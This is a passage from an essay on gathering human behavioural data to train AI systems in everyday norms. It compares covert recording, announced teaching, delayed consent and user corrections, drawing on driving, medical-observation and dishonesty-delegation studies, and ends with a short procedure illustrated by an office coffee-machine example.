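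Later research broadly agrees, with some complications. Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021) reports on a Florida Atlantic University survey of 352 people, most of whom preferred a less aggressive version of their own driving. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, gave 103 people written scenarios and asked how fast they would drive and how fast they would like an automated car to go. People tended to want the car to go slightly slower, but those with the most trust in automated cars wanted nearly the same speed. Distrust may therefore explain part of the gap, and it could shrink as people get used to the cars. Delmas and colleagues also mention a study in which older people preferred a car that drove faster than they now did. Schwager and colleagues consider the question unsettled, citing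 two studies on each side.

One study's solution was to have the system learn from drivers' corrections. In a simulator, 43 people drove a country road while a system controlled the car's speed, which they could override with the pedals or a lever whenever they liked. One version of the system ignored these corrections and the other learned from them. Average satisfaction was 3.69 out of 5 with the first version and 4.27 with the second, and the share of time people spent correcting the car fell from 55% to 23%. Everybody tried the learning version second, so practice may have contributed.

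Corrections suit this target because people are reacting to the machine's behaviour instead of displaying their own. They work best when each person has their own machine, as in that study. If the whole office corrects one kitchen robot, people again have a reason to steer it.

People may also want a machine to follow a higher or lower moral standard than their own. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* reports that people programmed automated vehicles to be more cooperative than they were when driving themselves. It attributes this difference to the immediate selfish reward being less prominent when people program a vehicle in advance. The research involved 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

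Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found the reverse. Participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls, and could cheat by reporting a higher number than they had rolled. About 95% were honest when they made the reports themselves. Others had a machine report for them:

- About 75% were honest when they had to write the machine's rule for each roll.
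- About 50% were honest when they chose one of three sets of examples to train it.
- About 15% were honest when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

Köbis and colleagues think that examples and vague goals let people get a machine to cheat without having to tell it to. Their participants chose ready-made sets of examples rather than giving demonstrations, and only a few cents were at stake. Still, this is a reason not to assume that people who knowingly train an AI will always hold it to a higher standard than their own. If they profit from its behaviour and don't have to spell out what they want, they may train it to do things they would be ashamed to do themselves. A developer might get a more honest answer by asking for an explicit rule.

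Some of what people want from an AI has no counterpart in human behavior. Many respondents in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) wanted an AI to do much of a task but leave important decisions or final approval to them. One wanted it to act "autonomously" but also wanted "to approve and review major changes". No recording of that person doing the task alone could reveal this, because they had nobody to ask for approval. One category of wishes in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) is that an AI should follow rules "even when unwatched". For somebody who wants that, covert records of people breaking rules would teach the AI the wrong behavior.

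### Telling people, but not when

Several methods fall between covert observation and announced teaching. One is to ask people for general permission to record them without saying when.

Medical researchers observe covertly by sending actors who pose as patients. For *Quality of care for tuberculosis and HIV in the private health sector*, researchers in South Africa asked 385 doctors to accept up to three such visits over six months, without telling them when the actors would come or what symptoms they would portray. In *Use of Simulated Patients to Evaluate Combined Oral Contraceptive Dispensing Practices*, pharmacists could phone the researchers if they suspected a visit, and the researchers dropped any visit that a pharmacist had detected.

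By the last section's estimate, a random four weeks of recording in a year would raise the office cleaning rate only from 60% to 62%. A bigger problem may be that the people who agree to take part differ from those who refuse. In South Africa, 57% of the doctors agreed. Suppose the same share of office workers agree, and that those who agree clean the machine 66% of the time and the rest 52% (invented rates, which average 60%). The developer's estimate of $w$ would then be 0.26 too high, which is a fifth of the error from announcing the AI in the usual way.

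The notice can also change behaviour if it sounds like an inspection. In *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior*, researchers tested whether announcing an evaluation would itself affect prescribing. They told clinics in Jinan, China, three weeks ahead that an anonymous patient would come to evaluate them, and offered feedback that could include publishing the results. A developer who wants ordinary behaviour should avoid suggesting that demonstrators will be scored.

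It may also help to ask for consent on a different day from the recording. Two of the nine doctors filmed in Ibadan, Nigeria, for *Development of a video-observation method for examining doctors' clinical and interpersonal skills* recommended this so that doctors would be less conscious of the camera.

### Waiting for people to forget

Another option is to tell people everything, record for a long time and discard the beginning. Leonard and Masatu (2006), in *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect*, give perhaps the clearest evidence that this can work. They interviewed patients who had seen the Tanzanian doctors before and after the observers arrived. The quality of care patients reported rose by 13 percentage points on the observers' arrival, then fell steadily, and was close to its old level between the 10th and 15th consultation. *Video recording as a data collection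 method in vulnerable populations* describes researchers who filmed each patient five times and never used the first film.

A developer cannot easily tell when the effect has gone. Leonard and Masatu could tell because they had figures from before the observers arrived. Without these, a developer sees only that behaviour has stopped changing. If the office cleaning rate falls from 85% and settles at 70%, the new rate will look normal, but $w$ will still be 0.44 too high. *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior* found little change in people's physical activity during open monitoring, but acknowledges that they might have changed their activity on the first day and kept it at that level.

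A measuring device that people already have can help show whether they behave differently when they know they are being recorded. In *Measurement Reactivity to Hip-Worn Accelerometry Among Adolescent Females*, girls wore an ordinary fitness tracker both with and without a research device, so the researchers could compare the two periods. In the office, the coffee machine's own count of cleaning cycles could allow the same comparison. Recording with familiar equipment may also reduce the change in behavior. *Isolating the role of researcher observation on reactivity* found that people's activity changed little, if at all, when researchers began to observe them without introducing an unfamiliar device, although some participants were already used to tracking themselves.

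Waiting may not help at all with people who are teaching, given how long the change lasted in the experiments by Treiman and colleagues.

### Asking afterwards

A developer can also record first and ask for consent later. In the earlier maintenance log example, this would make the estimate of $w$ only about 0.24 too high.

Asking to use an old log is morally very different from asking to use a secret recording that the developer has just made. The log was made for another reason, and a person who refuses keeps it out of the AI. A person who refuses after being secretly recorded has still been recorded. Secret recording also faces legal limits and damages trust. Asking afterwards is therefore a good way to get consent for records that already exist, but it usually doesn't justify making new ones in secret.

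### Ordinary records first, then a lesson

For most norms, the most promising compromise is to collect records of ordinary behavior by one of these methods, then hold an announced session in which people explain how their conduct differs from what they think is right. The records come first because people who have taught an AI may not go back to behaving normally.

Basu and colleagues' experiment is a useful model. They recorded people driving and later had them judge the results without knowing whose driving it was. A developer in the office could show staff anonymous episodes and ask whether the person in each did the right thing, what the staff would do, and what they would want an AI to do. The staff could then demonstrate how to handle rare cases, such as a leak.

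Explanations can clarify what a recording leaves unclear. In an earlier driving study that Schwager and colleagues describe, one driver pressed the accelerator four times as the car slowed for two lower speed limits. The driver wrote that they wanted the car to slow down later and more smoothly. A system that copied the four bursts of acceleration would not have driven smoothly, so it would have displeased the driver again.

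Suppose the office log covers 100 coffees, and workers cleaned the machine after 60 of them. In the session, everyone agrees that you needn't clean when there is a queue, which was the case for 10 of the other 40. The remaining 30 were lapses. The forecast is still 60%, but the conduct that people approve of would have produced 90%. Neither the log nor the announced 85% contains that figure, and the workers behind the 85% may have been cleaning in front of queues. The staff might add that a robot should wait for the queue to clear and then clean every time. (These figures are invented too.)

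People don't always give accurate explanations. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) notes that people tend to misreport sensitive behaviour in ways that make them look good. A worker may invent a queue to excuse a dirty machine, but the times in the log can often show whether there was a queue. It is harder to check whether people sincerely hold the standards they describe. They should at least have less to defend when judging a stranger's episode than when judging their own.

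### A short procedure

1. **Write down what the AI will do with the norm.** Ordering cleaning supplies requires a forecast, advising a new employee requires what people approve of, and running a kitchen robot requires what people want a robot to do.
2. **For a forecast, start with existing records or anonymous counts.** If these aren't available or lawful, use a general notice with unannounced dates. If people must know exactly when the developer is recording, record for a long time and compare the result with a small unaware sample.
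3. **For what people approve of, collect ordinary records before any teaching.** Then ask people privately about the norm and its exceptions, and have them demonstrate the rare cases.
4. **For what people want an AI to do, let them try it and correct it.** Ask which decisions they want to keep for themselves. Where they stand to gain at someone else's expense, ask them to state the rule in words.
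5. **Before collecting a large sample, collect a small one of another kind.** If the two agree, use the cheaper method. If they disagree, find out why first.

Some mistakes will show up only after the AI is in use. A forecast based on data from announced teaching will tend to be too high where people haven't heard about the AI. In the office, the developer might expect 68% of workers to clean the fiddlier machine and find that 36% do.

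If the developer has treated covertly observed behavior as behavior people approve of, the AI will pass on bad habits, perhaps by telling new employees that nobody minds a dirty machine. If demonstrators who knew they were teaching left out the exceptions they normally make, staff will complain that the AI is stricter than any of their colleagues. If the developer has confused what people do with what they want a machine to do, users will keep overriding the AI in the same direction, as when passengers repeatedly slow down a car that copies their own driving.

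Asking people whether the AI behaves as they do is a poor test. Most of the students in Basu and colleagues' study would have said that a car drove like them when it actually drove more cautiously.
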